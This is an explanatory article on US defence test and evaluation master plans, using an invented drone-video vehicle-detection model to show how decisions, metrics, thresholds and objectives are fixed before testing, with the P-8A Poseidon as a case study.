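# Test and evaluation master plans: fixing metrics, objectives and thresholds before AI systems are tested

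## What a test and evaluation master plan is

A test and evaluation master plan (TEMP) is the approved document that sets out all of a defence programme's testing. It covers what testers will measure, what result is good enough, how much testing they need, what it will cost and which decisions the results will inform. The programme writes it before testing starts and revises it as the system develops. Faster or smaller programmes write an equivalent document called a test and evaluation strategy, and US guidance treats the two together. The same rules apply to aircraft, ships, office software and systems that contain AI.

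An invented case shows the problem that a test and evaluation master plan addresses. A programme office buys a model that picks out vehicles in drone video. In a test on 400 clips, the model finds 94 per cent of the vehicles in daylight and 71 per cent at dusk, and raises a false alarm about every ten minutes. The developer calls this a success because the daylight figure beats the system now in service. The analysts who would use the model call it a failure because they do much of their work at dusk. Someone proposes averaging the two figures, and someone else proposes running another 200 clips. All of these positions are reasonable, and they cannot settle the matter from the data because nobody wrote down beforehand which conditions counted, what detection rate was acceptable in each, or how many clips were needed to measure it.

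This is ad hoc testing, in which the testers choose the measures, the amount of testing or the pass criteria as the work proceeds, or after they have seen results. It is useful, above all for finding faults that nobody thought to look for. But it is a weak basis for deciding whether to buy or field a system, since anyone who wants a particular answer can look for the measure that gives it. With a TEMP, the office would have had to agree on the dusk figure before anyone knew whom it would favour.

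### Decision points

A defence programme needs approval from a senior official, the milestone decision authority, at several decision points on its way to the field. For major equipment, these are Milestones A, B and C, followed by a decision on full-rate production. The Department of Defense's current manual on the plans, DoD Manual 5000.100, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), requires a programme to have an approved test and evaluation master plan (TEMP) at Milestone A, and to update it and have it approved again for each later decision.

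| Decision | What the official authorises | What the TEMP must contain by then |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | Work to mature the technology and reduce risk | A strategy for an early operational assessment and for live-fire testing |
| Milestone B | Engineering development, and the formal start of the programme | Strategies for contractor, developmental and initial operational testing, and the number of test articles to buy |
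| Milestone C | Production at a low rate, or a limited deployment | An update that reflects what testing has shown so far |
| Full-rate production | Production in quantity | An update covering any follow-on testing |

The programme must fix the number of test articles by Milestone B, years before the main operational trial, and this decision limits how much hardware will be available for that trial.

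Software programmes instead make decisions about releases, starting with a minimum viable product, then the first release fit for use in the field, and then each later release. Test events are aligned with the product roadmap. A programme must have a plan to enter the "middle tier" pathway, which exists to prototype and field equipment quickly. In every pathway, the plan includes an integrated decision support key, a table that matches each decision with the evidence for it.

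### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building the system, mostly in controlled conditions, to find faults and check that it meets its technical requirements. For the drone model, they would measure detection rates on labelled clips, vary the light and video quality, fix what went wrong and run the clips again.

Operational testing checks whether the system does its job in the field. DoD Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines it as testing a system representative of what the forces will receive, under realistic, combat-like conditions with typical military users, and evaluating the results. The contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would in real deployments, so the people who built the system cannot give it extra help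 during the test.

This testing is used to judge operational effectiveness and operational suitability. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which the unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. The test covers the whole unit, including the analysts, their training and their communications. Operational suitability is the degree to which the forces can put the system into field use and keep it there, which includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training and the human interface. A detector with excellent scores in bench tests can fail both if it raises so many false alarms that analysts stop looking at its alerts.

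Operational tests vary widely in how much testing they involve. An early operational assessment may be only an analysis of design documents and early data. An operational assessment uses pre-production systems, with trained units as far as possible. Initial operational test and evaluation is the full trial, run end to end with production-representative equipment and trained operators. The Department of Defense requires it before full-rate production of major equipment and does not accept an operational assessment in its place. Follow-on testing covers later modifications, new threats and performance that has degraded in service. The department expects to do this testing more dynamically for AI-enabled systems because they keep changing. Middle-tier programmes hold an operational demonstration, which must meet the standard of a full initial trial if the system is going straight into service.

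In practice the two kinds of testing overlap. The department encourages integrated tests, in which one event yields data for both purposes, partly because design faults are cheaper to fix when testers find them early. A programme could then count only the developmental runs that went well. To prevent this, the instruction requires operational testers to set out a formal scoring process, with criteria for deciding which data are fit to use, before they start collecting data in integrated tests. A third kind, live-fire testing, checks whether a system survives attack, including cyberattack, and whether a weapon has its intended effect.

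### The people involved

The programme manager has to deliver the system and answers to the decision authority for its cost, schedule and performance. The manager therefore has a stake in favourable test results, which helps explain much of the rest of the arrangement.

At the start of the programme, the manager charters a test team, officially called the working-level integrated product team or integrated test team. It brings together users, developmental and operational testers, intelligence staff, safety officers, certifying authorities and, where needed, statisticians and AI specialists. A chief developmental tester chairs it, according to *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, a reference page from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's acquisition staff. The team first helps write the system's requirements, to make sure they can be measured and tested,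 and then drafts the plan.

The independent operational testers work for an operational test agency. Each military department has one, which reports directly to the head of the service, plans and runs the operational tests, and gives its own verdict on effectiveness and suitability. For programmes on a special oversight list, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, here called the operational test office) approves the plan, analyses the data separately, and reports to Congress and the department's leadership.

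These reports are advisory, and the decision authority weighs them along with cost, schedule and military need before deciding.

The front page of an older template, in *TEMP Guide 2.1* (2013), shows who must agree to the plan. The programme manager signs to submit it, then the programme's executive officer, the operational test agency and a representative of the users sign to concur, and the approving officials sign last. The Department of Defense's current manual keeps this idea, describing the plan in its policy statement as codifying an agreement between the programme manager and those with a stake in the testing.

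### What the document contains

The manual prescribes three parts. The first describes the programme and the system: upcoming decisions, the mission, the users, the operating environment and its threats, the performance requirements, and any AI-enabled or autonomous functions. It also lists the members of the test team and specifies who will hold the test data and who may see them. In the drone case, this part would record that analysts work at dusk.

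The second part of the plan, the test programme, opens with the decision support key and a schedule. The schedule must leave time between tests to correct faults, and time after them to analyse the results before the decision is due. The plan then describes each test event, including its purpose, the system configuration, the operators, the conditions, the variables to record and the sample size. Where appropriate, it also gives the test's statistical power (how likely the test is to detect a real difference) and confidence (how far the result can be trusted). The last subsection lists the limitations of the testing and proposed ways to address them.

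For any event, the manual allows the plan to state either how much testing there will be or how testers will decide the amount. This is sensible for a trial several years off, but it means that a programme can have an approved plan that does not yet state the number of trials.

The third part covers resources: test articles, ranges and facilities, instruments, targets, personnel, and a budget broken down by fiscal year. The budget matters because a plan to test at dusk, for example, is of little use until someone has funded the dusk flights.

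Three other kinds of document are easy to confuse with a TEMP. The first is a detailed test plan, which covers a single event. The operational test agency writes it in line with the approved TEMP, adding the location, the order of the runs, the procedure for collecting data and any instructions that could affect the outcome. One TEMP may have a dozen or more of these plans under it.

A requirements document states what the system must be able to do. That document and the programme's baseline agreement normally set the thresholds (the minimum acceptable values) and objectives (the better values users would like). The TEMP adopts these and adds how to test whether the system meets them. If the requirement for the drone model is vague about light conditions, even a well-organised test programme will be vague about them, which is why testers want to be involved in setting the requirements.

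A scientific preregistration is closer in purpose to a TEMP. A researcher lodges the hypotheses, sample size and analysis with a registry before seeing the data, so that readers can later tell planned tests from those added afterwards. Ordinarily nobody has to approve a preregistration and no money depends on it. It guards against hindsight because the time-stamped original stays on record. A TEMP needs the signatures of people with different interests, commits funds, and serves a decision about a particular system. The public seldom sees it. The department also expects the test team to update it as data come in, so it can guard against hindsight only if somebody controls the revisions.

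### Origins and current status

Before 1983 the military services ran the operational tests of their own weapons and reported the results up their own chains of command. Members of Congress suspected that the reports overstated the performance of weapons the services wanted to buy. The defence authorisation act passed in September 1983 created a director of operational test and evaluation, inside the Pentagon but outside the services, who must report to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. The office has recently come under strain. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported on the effects of staff cuts, and Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported on the removal of the office's public reports from its website.

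For years DOT&E shaped TEMPs mainly through advice. Its *TEMP Guidebook* (2012) took the template from the department's general acquisition handbook and added margin callouts with links to policy and sample passages. New editions followed, the last in January 2017. A covering memorandum in DOT&E's *TEMP Guidebook 3.1a* asked readers to use common sense in applying the guidance and said the office would judge plans on content, not format.

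DoD Manual 5000.100, effective 9 December 2024, cancelled the guidebook and replaced it with binding procedures. It cut the template from four parts to three and began requiring the risk assessments used to set the scope of testing. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* describes the manual as one of five that accompany Instruction 5000.98, another of which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The guidebook is still available in DOT&E's *Guidance Archive* and may be useful to people drafting a plan, because the manual has no sample passages.

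The manual governs only the operational and live-fire content of the plan. Developmental testing falls under a different Pentagon office and an older instruction, 5000.89. The operational test office's archive lists that instruction as superseded, yet the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), issued in February, still relied on it as authority. (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) A programme manager writing a single TEMP therefore works from two sets of rules owned by different offices.

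The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries as late as July 2026, still showed the 2024 manual as in force and unamended. But the manual refers major programmes to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System for their requirements, and a Pentagon memorandum of August 2025 ordered that system abolished. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has also recommended revising Pentagon test policy to require testers to help shape acquisition strategies and to make testing more iterative, with continuing input from users. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations in GAO's report and partly with five, so the manual may well change.

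Other countries have similar documents. The British Ministry of Defence uses an Integrated Test, Evaluation and Acceptance Plan, which covers planning through to acceptance, when the customer agrees that the system meets its requirements. In 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive on developing and using AI that applies alongside ordinary test planning. Australia's Department of Defence has adopted both the American idea and its name, and its major projects write a Test and Evaluation Master Plan.

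## How the plan ties each decision to evidence

A team writing a TEMP works backward from decisions to tests. It first identifies what the decision authority will have to decide and what evidence would help, then determines which tests are worth running. The Department of Defense's manual describes this work as a series of steps, although several overlap and a team repeats most of them before each new decision.

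The drone-video model is a worked example, with every detail and figure invented. The model processes video from a small drone and draws a box around anything it classes as a vehicle. An analyst checks each box, then either dismisses it or reports the vehicle to a patrol on the ground. The programme follows the software pathway, and this time the office writes its plan before anyone runs a test.

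### Setting the scope of the testing

The programme manager charters the test team while the office is still writing its acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying the system. The charter establishes the team's leadership and its sub-groups on subjects such as simulation, reliability and survival under attack. At the same time, the independent operational testers draft a test concept. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, the concept includes a first design for the main operational trial and a list of developmental events whose data might also serve operational purposes. The testers must also have a way to recheck data they have already accepted, because later hardware or software changes may have made it unreliable. For example, retraining the drone model would put every earlier detection score in doubt.

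The team then lists the coming decisions. Some are acquisition decisions, such as approval to field the system. Others are programme decisions, which are technical, such as whether a design passes a gate review or a simulation is accurate enough to use. An interim decision needs only a preliminary evaluation, but a decision to field the system or produce it in quantity needs a full finding on effectiveness and suitability. Updates after fielding require that finding to be reassessed. The drone office's main decisions are whether to give the minimum viable product to a trial group of analysts, whether to release the model to units in the field, and whether to replace the fielded version with a retrained one.

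The team next carries out a mission-based risk assessment, working out how the mission could fail and what an enemy could do to make it fail. The manual's example uses system-theoretic process analysis, a form of hazard analysis that treats accidents and failed missions as losses of control. For the drone model, the team would trace the chain from camera to model to analyst to patrol, looking for points where control could be lost. Jamming could degrade the video, or the model could draw a box around a decoy. An analyst could dismiss a real truck after an hour of false alarms, even though all the equipment was working as designed. The team ranks these weaknesses, works out when an enemy could exploit them and estimates the effect on the mission, using both statistical models and expert judgement. Here it would conclude that the tests must include dusk, decoys, a poor video link and analysts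 near the end of a shift.

The team must also decide how much independent testing each decision needs and how much it can rely on earlier tests. The Department of Defense calls this the risk-based level of test assessment and suggests nine factors, including the complexity of the system, the consequences of a failure, the quality of the requirements, the adequacy of the developer's own testing and how closely the test environment resembles operations. Suppose the drone model's developer has tested it thoroughly, but almost entirely on daytime clips. The team could accept much of the daytime data and do most of its independent testing on dusk clips. The department does not weight the factors, so two competent teams could choose different amounts of testing from the same facts. But each team would have to write down its reasons, and others could challenge them before the test.

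### The integrated decision support key

The integrated decision support key combines the results of these steps. For each decision, the team enters the relevant measures, the criteria the system should meet at that stage of development, the data needed to evaluate it and the events that will produce the data. Three rows of the drone model's key might look like this.

| Decision (invented example) | Question | Measure | Criterion | Data source | Event |
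|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the minimum viable product to trial analysts | Does the model find enough vehicles to be worth the analysts' time? | Share of vehicles the model boxes, by light level | At least 85% by day and 75% at dusk | Labelled clips the developer has not seen | Bench test |
| Release the model to units in the field | Can analysts using the model report vehicles in time for a patrol to act? | Share of vehicles at dusk that analysts report within two minutes | At least 85%, with 80% confidence | Analysts' reports, checked against trackers on the vehicles | Field trial |
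| Replace the fielded version with a retrained one | Has retraining made the model worse in either light level? | Change in detection rate, by light level | No fall of more than 2 percentage points | Both versions, run on the same withheld clips | Regression test |

The criteria come from the users' requirements and from analysis of the mission. With this key in place, the dusk score of 71 per cent that the office disagreed about would have missed the criterion in the first row. The bench test in the first row measures the model alone, but the field trial in the second measures analysts using the model, because the release decision depends on what the whole unit can do.

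A complete key would be much longer. The release decision would need at least one more row for false alarms, and others for reliability and cyberattack. The department also expects the key to cover data on individual components, such as the camera, and on the other systems the model has to work with. One event can provide evidence for several rows, so the team can look for an earlier test that would answer a question more cheaply, or leave the question for a later one. The team can also use the table to find decisions that no event will provide evidence for, and events that may waste money because they inform no decision.

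The Department of Defense intends the key to change as the system matures and the evidence becomes more definite. This is hard to manage in a static document, so researchers have tried to build digital versions. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) reports one attempt, made by a university team for the operational test office. The team invented a programme for a robotic vehicle that had to carry troops and cargo across a minefield, and used a Lego robot to represent the vehicle. They linked a digital TEMP and decision key to models of the robot and its mission, ran physical tests, and held a mock design review with the office's staff. A performance problem found in a test or simulation could then lead to changes in the design and the remaining tests.

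This trial showed that the links can work on a small, unclassified system with cooperative users. It gave no evidence that officials make better decisions with a key than without one. The researchers recommended using data from real programmes next, and had begun to examine records from the Littoral Combat Ship, a class of US Navy warship.

### Describing a test event

The plan needs to describe each event in the key in enough detail to justify the amount of testing and secure the resources. The field trial in the second row can serve as the example.

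The description first states the purpose, which is to find out whether analysts using the model can report vehicles quickly enough for a patrol to act. It then records the configuration, which is the exact version of the model and the drone, camera, ground station and video link used with it. If the developer later changes the model, readers can tell that the results belong to the older version. The users are twelve analysts from units that will receive the model, with only the training those units will get. They work ordinary shifts, by day and at dusk, with video of open ground and woodland. The threats, taken from the mission-based risk assessment, are decoy vehicles, camouflage nets and jamming of the video link.

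The description also covers the variables. A response variable is the outcome testers measure, in this case whether an analyst correctly reports a vehicle within two minutes. A factor is a condition they vary on purpose, and its levels are the settings they use. Light is a factor with two levels, day and dusk. If the team leaves haze out of its factors and half the dusk flights happen to be hazy, it will struggle to tell how much of a poor score was due to the light.

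The plan specifies 200 vehicle passes at dusk and 200 by day, and justifies this sample size statistically. Analysts meet the dusk criterion if they report at least 175 of the 200 vehicles. Assuming the passes are independent, analysts who report 90 per cent of vehicles in the long run would meet the criterion about nine times in ten, while those who report 85 per cent would meet it less than one time in five.

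The last item is the entrance criteria, the conditions that must hold before the event can start. For the field trial, the model must have passed its bench test, the analysts must have finished their training, and the trackers on the vehicles must be working. Without these criteria, the programme might spend its flying budget on a version already known to be inadequate.

### Limitations and resources

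No test fully reproduces operations, so the team has to list each test's limitations in the plan. For each one, it estimates, in numbers where possible, the effect on what people will learn about the system, on the forces that will use it, and on cost and schedule. It also proposes a remedy and lists the resources needed. The drone trial takes place in summer with ten trucks of three types, so it can provide no evidence about snow and little about other vehicles. The team might propose two extra flights in January, or simulated snow scenes, although it would first have to check the simulation against real video.

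An official who read only that the model had met its criterion could easily assume that the result applied in winter. It also helps to write the list before the trial, because developers who already know the score have an incentive to argue that the conditions were unrealistic only if they dislike the score.

Resources belong in the same document so that anyone can trace a funding cut to the evidence it would remove. The Department of Defense requires the team to match each resource to a test event and to the organisation that will provide it. The drone trial needs ten trucks fitted with trackers, eight evenings of dusk flights, twelve analysts released from their normal duties and people to check the video. If someone later cuts four of the evenings to save money, the team can see that the trial would lose about 100 dusk passes and that the release decision would rest on weaker evidence.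 Operational testing cannot begin until the approving official has accepted the plan, including its projected funding.

### Access to the developer's data

The developer holds much of the evidence about a system, and the government may be unable to get it unless the contract grants a right to it. The department therefore requires the office to include an early version of the test plan in its request for proposals, before it has chosen a developer. The contract must give testers the developer's test plans before testing begins, and the data and reports afterward. Testers must be able to attend the developer's tests and design reviews, and have access to its facilities, development networks and simulation tools. The contract must also cover the developer's plans for fixing serious faults found in government testing.

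For AI, the terms must cover the training data, documented in data cards, which briefly describe a dataset's origin and contents. They must also cover the developer's methods and metrics for testing the AI components, and data from its evaluations of the algorithms. The drone office needs this access for its first decision, because if its supposedly unseen clips came from the same flights as the training clips, the bench test would probably overstate how well the model performs on new ground.

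### Tailoring the plan to the pathway

All programmes use the same twelve subsections, but what goes in them depends on the acquisition pathway. The Department of Defense sets a different emphasis for each of the four pathways below.

| Pathway | Evidence that the decision key must cover | Treatment of test events |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | Quick answers on the critical operational issues | Top-level descriptions, with assessments before and after deployment |
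| Rapid prototyping | Maturity of the technology, performance of the prototype, and how the programme will leave a usable capability with the forces | An operational demonstration that builds on earlier prototype tests |
| Major equipment | Technology maturity at Milestone A, ability to meet contractual and essential performance requirements at Milestone B, and operational performance at all three milestones | Detailed scope for each event, updated for each milestone |
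| Software | Readiness of each release, including checks inside the development process | Automated and manual tests that follow the delivery schedule, with users involved throughout |

If a commander needed the drone model urgently, the office might run one short trial at dusk before deployment and finish the evaluation in the field. If the model were a rapid prototype, it would need evidence on safety, reliability and its ability to work with other systems, and the office could put the whole test plan inside its acquisition strategy. On the software pathway, where the example began, the team must explain how automated tools will keep the decision key current as requirements change and how it will use test results in a yearly assessment of the software's value to its users.

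On 15 January 2026, the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the requirements system that the manual names for major equipment, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

### Where the links break

A complete decision key is still useless if its entries are too vague. For example, a row in the drone model's key might list the decision as "review model maturity", the measure as "accuracy" and the criterion as "acceptable performance". Almost any result would fit, and nobody could tell from the row how a good or bad result might change what the official does. The row would be useful if it listed a specific action, such as releasing the model to units, and a result that would count against taking it.

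Programmes can also collect data that inform no decision. The drone records its battery temperature, flight path and signal strength whether or not anyone has a use for them. Some of these data are worth keeping because they may help engineers trace a fault. But storing and analysing them costs money, and having them renews the temptation to pick a flattering measure after the test.

Useful data can also arrive too late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) draws on documents from eight weapon programmes and interviews with test officials. Navy operational testers told the auditors that many programmes put off testing while they deal with other problems, and that the acquisition system gives managers no incentive to approach testers early.

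The same audit found problems at the first step, forming the test team. Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not sought testers' input on the acquisition strategy, and some programmes had formed their test teams only after the strategy was finished. By then it can be difficult to get access to the developer's data. Air Force testers depend on acquisition officials to obtain data and models through the contract, and the testers told GAO that this had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. The audit also found that the acquisition strategy for the T-7A, a training jet, did not describe timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model.

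The T-7A and several of the other programmes began long before the 2024 rules took effect, so the audit is better evidence of established habits than of how well the current rules work. The rules are still uneven. The instruction on operational testing calls for testers to help shape the acquisition strategy in every pathway, but the older instruction on developmental testing does so only for software and middle-tier programmes. In March 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation on early input from testers as open. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* lists a new manual on acquiring and managing technical data, issued in November 2025.

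If the drone office had already signed its contract without access terms, it could still run its own field trial. But it would have to ask the developer for the training data needed to check the bench test, and the developer, no longer competing for the work, could charge a high price for it.

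## How metrics, thresholds and objectives are chosen

The office will not release the drone model to units in the field unless analysts using it report at least 85 per cent of vehicles at dusk within two minutes. Anyone asked to sign the plan could reasonably ask why the figure is 85 and not 75 or 95, and a good answer starts with the mission.

### From mission need to number

Suppose an enemy force moves supplies by truck along forest tracks at dusk. Planners expect about 20 trucks an evening, and they estimate that the force cannot keep fighting if three or fewer get through. The patrols therefore need to stop at least 17 of the 20, or 85 per cent. A truck takes about ten minutes to drive from the area under the drone to the nearest road junction, and a patrol needs eight minutes to reach the junction, which leaves the analysts two minutes.

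The requirement is that a unit with the system can report trucks at dusk early enough for a patrol to stop them. The measure and threshold in the decision key follow from this requirement. The users set the objective at 95 per cent because, if only one truck in 20 got through, the commander could send one of the patrols elsewhere.

Each step depends on an estimate. If the enemy sent 40 trucks, the patrols would have to stop 37, and the threshold would rise to 92.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that patrols stop every truck the analysts report in time. If they stopped only nine in ten of those, analysts would have to report about 94 per cent in time. In the last edition of its guidebook, DOT&E (2017) asked programmes to give the operational rationale for their requirements, or a reference to it, from the first version of the plan onward. An official who learns that the convoys have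 doubled in size can then tell which threshold to review.

Engineers also need a figure for the model alone. If analysts report only vehicles that the model has boxed, and report 95 per cent of those in time, the model must box about 89.5 per cent of vehicles at dusk for the unit to reach 85 per cent. Under the decision key, the model needs to box only 75 per cent before trial analysts receive the minimum viable product. The lower figure is reasonable because no patrol depends on this early version yet and the trial should help the developer improve it.

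Thresholds and objectives have different uses once testing begins. A unit that scores 84 per cent has missed the threshold. The developer can use the objective to see which improvements the users would value, and the manager can trade performance between the two figures for other features. The manager could accept 88 per cent in exchange for a lighter drone, but could not accept 80 per cent without a change to the requirement. If the users set both figures at the same value, the manager cannot make such trades. An objective may also have little effect if the contract pays the developer the same fee for 86 per cent as for 95.

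### Key performance parameters

A key performance parameter is one of the few performance requirements that users consider essential to the mission, stated with a threshold and usually an objective. Key system attributes are requirements that are important but not essential. Critical technical parameters are engineering measures that indicate whether the design is progressing as planned. The guidebook instructed programmes to list all of these in the plan, each with its threshold, its objective and the paragraph of the requirements document that it came from.

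Programmes also listed their critical operational issues, which DOT&E wanted to be few and about the mission. For the drone, one issue would be whether the unit can stop supply trucks at dusk. A threshold can help answer such a question, but a system may meet several thresholds and the unit may still be unable to stop the trucks.

This can happen because some measures describe the mission and others describe the equipment. The share of trucks that analysts report in time is a mission measure. The model's detection rate on labelled clips, the delay in the video link and the drone's flight time are technical measures. Only the mission measure comes close to what the decision authority wants to know, but technical measures are cheaper to collect and easier to repeat. They also suit contracts because the developer controls the result, whereas a developer could fairly refuse to guarantee how well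 tired analysts will perform.

According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the US Air Force, both developmental and operational testers examine whether a system can achieve its key performance parameters. If the users have chosen only technical measures as key parameters, both groups can report that the system meets all of them before anyone knows whether it can accomplish its mission.

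### The P-8A patrol aircraft

The US Navy's P-8A Poseidon is a patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737. It replaced the P-3C, and its main job is to find and attack submarines. The programme's status report at the end of 2012, *P-8A December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013), described the aircraft as on track to meet all of its key performance parameters. But before the main trial, the operational test office, DOT&E, had warned that the latest software left faults that could make the aircraft less effective in all its missions.

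The trial ran from September 2012 to March 2013 and included 93 flights, some during fleet exercises near Guam, Britain and Japan. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon*, the aircraft's entry in the office's fiscal 2013 report, contains many good results. Flight performance met or exceeded requirements, and the aircraft could fly more than 4,000 nautical miles without refuelling. It took off on time 93.6 per cent of the time. Hardware reliability and maintenance beat their thresholds, and availability exceeded the 60 per cent the Navy required for initial fielding.

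The aircraft could also search a small area for a submarine about as well as the P-3C if other information had already indicated where to look. But it had no equivalent of the P-3C's system for searching a broad area with sound. DOT&E concluded that its submarine search provided "only a small fraction" of what most Navy operational plans needed. The office also found the aircraft not effective for gathering intelligence.

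In January 2014, soon after these findings became public, the commander of the Pacific Fleet said the aircraft was exceeding its key performance parameters "by a wide margin" (*Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes*, 2014). If the commander and the testers were both right, the key parameters cannot have required the broad-area search that the Navy's own plans relied on. The commander's claim did not hold for every key parameter, though. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon* entry for fiscal 2014 rated the aircraft only partially compliant with the one for exchanging information with other forces, a shortfall unrelated to whether its sensors could find a submarine.

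*Kendall Pushes Back on Criticism of Navy's P-8A Poseidon* (Magnuson, 2014) reported that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, called the test report factually correct but incomplete and considered the programme relatively successful. The Navy was buying the aircraft in increments and had always meant to add broad-area search later. Fielding a useful aircraft first and improving it afterwards is often sensible, but the improvement took time. DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon* entry for 2015 found that the new search system worked in some conditions but did not deliver the full capability the Navy required. In August 2018 DOT&E removed the aircraft from formal oversight but continued to watch the search system as a separate programme.

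The test plan worked well. The Navy completed the trial in line with the approved TEMP, and the testers judged the aircraft against its intended missions as well as its parameters. If the plan had covered only the parameters, the decision authority might have received a report showing only passes. The weakness was the choice of parameters, which the Navy had made years earlier, and the aircraft already existed by the time of the trial.

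### Who sets thresholds after JCIDS

Until 2025, a service that wanted a major system wrote a requirements document with the key parameters and their thresholds, and sent it through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers from across the services, then reviewed and validated the document. In principle, this gave people outside the service a chance to object to a weak threshold before anyone built the system.

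In August 2025, Pentagon leaders ordered the Joint Requirements Oversight Council to stop validating the services' requirements documents, as far as the law allows. They reissued the order in November as the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). A requirement now counts as joint only if the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs a memorandum giving the legal basis for it. The Joint Staff then has 15 days to settle it, with one round of comments. The council now ranks the military's most pressing operational problems each year. A new board matches money to those problems and can, in exceptional cases, change or end a single service's requirement.

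For most programmes under the new Joint Forces Requirement Process, the service that will buy the system therefore sets the threshold. How much protection this removes depends on how well the old joint review worked. Kendall, who had since served as Air Force Secretary, thought it had added very little, telling Breaking Defense that the reviewers "never met a military service requirement they didn't like" (*Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo*, 2025). That is one former official's opinion, and the prospect of a review may still have made the services write better requirements. But the P-8A's parameters date from the years of joint review, so the review did not guarantee good parameters.

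Testers may be more affected by another part of the order, in which the Office of the Secretary of War told the services to look for ways to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed, lower cost or newer technology. This could free a programme from an obsolete requirement, but it could also let staff accept a failed test result in exchange for one of those benefits. If the drone unit scored 82 per cent at dusk against a threshold of 85, acquisition staff might argue that fielding the model six months early was worth the shortfall. They might be right, but their argument would be much easier to judge if the plan already explained what those three points meant for the mission.

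### Justifying the threshold

One way to justify a threshold is to start from the harm that the mission can tolerate, which in the convoy calculation is three trucks an evening. Offices also start from the performance of the system they are replacing, from human performance or from what developers can build.

The most convenient threshold is the performance of the system being replaced. Suppose analysts watching the video without the model report 70 per cent of trucks at dusk. A threshold of 70 per cent would ensure that the new system is no worse, which a unit deciding whether to switch would want to know. But the old system may never have been good enough. The P-8A matched the P-3C in several respects, including small-area search, but could not do everything the Navy's plans required. Old figures may also come from easier conditions, in which case the testers have to run both systems side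 by side.

Human performance is a natural standard when a model takes over a person's task. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a safety threshold. They argue that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, and that safety depends on the harm a system causes while pursuing its purpose, not on how often it achieves that purpose. The drone case supports their argument. Analysts who miss 15 per cent of trucks probably miss a varied mixture, because they get tired or look away. A model with the same score might miss every truck under one type of camouflage net, and an enemy who discovered this could use that net to get a whole convoy through. Human performance is still useful for judging whether the model is worth having, but the plan also needs a separate threshold for the model's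 performance in its worst condition.

Starting from tolerable harm ties the number most directly to the consequences, and this approach has the longest history in safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West trace it to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a far stricter target for designers. Starr also saw that people do not simply add up harms. Many would consider it worse for one person to lose a year to disability than for 365 people to lose a day each. Similarly, mistakenly stopping the same farmer 30 times in a month is different from stopping 30 drivers once each, although the false-alarm rate is the same.

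Harm-based thresholds have two weaknesses. The estimates can be poor, as the convoy figures showed, and somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, regulators and the public to set the acceptable level, and argue that AI companies have begun to set it themselves. Military planners can hardly hold a public debate on each drone, but they can make sure that the model's sellers don't set the acceptable level of harm.

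The last approach is to ask what developers can build. This prevents an office from demanding something impossible and waiting years for it. Used alone, it makes the test nearly worthless, because a developer whose prototype scores 80 per cent will naturally advise a threshold of about 80, which reflects what the product can already do rather than what the mission requires.

The approaches work better together. In the drone case, the threshold of 85 per cent is based on how much harm is tolerable. The analysts already achieve 70 per cent, so there is no reason to buy a model that would leave the unit below that. The developer's evidence can be used to check both figures. If the best available model would get the unit to only 80 per cent, the office knows it needs another patrol or a second sensor. Quietly lowering the threshold to 80 would hide that need.

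### Accuracy, precision and recall

The office must also choose what to count, and the obvious choice is often a bad one for a system that sorts things into classes. Suppose engineers cut an hour of dusk video into 10,000 image tiles, of which 100 contain vehicles. The model correctly flags 90 of those 100 tiles, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 empty ones, producing 99 false alarms.

| | Model flags the tile | Model does not flag it |
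|---|---|---|
| Tile contains a vehicle | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Tile is empty | 99 false positives (FP) | 9,801 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Question | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all tiles did the model get right? | (TP + TN) / all tiles | 9,891 / 10,000 = 98.91% |
| Precision | What share of flagged tiles contain a vehicle? | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 189 = about 48% |
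| Recall | What share of the tiles with vehicles did the model flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | What share of empty tiles did it wrongly flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 99 / 9,900 = 1% |

A program that never reports a vehicle would be right about all 9,900 empty tiles and score 99 per cent for accuracy, slightly more than the working model's 98.91 per cent. With an accuracy threshold of 99 per cent, the office would reject the working model and accept the one that finds nothing. This happens whenever the thing users care about is rare, because the empty tiles then make up most of the score.

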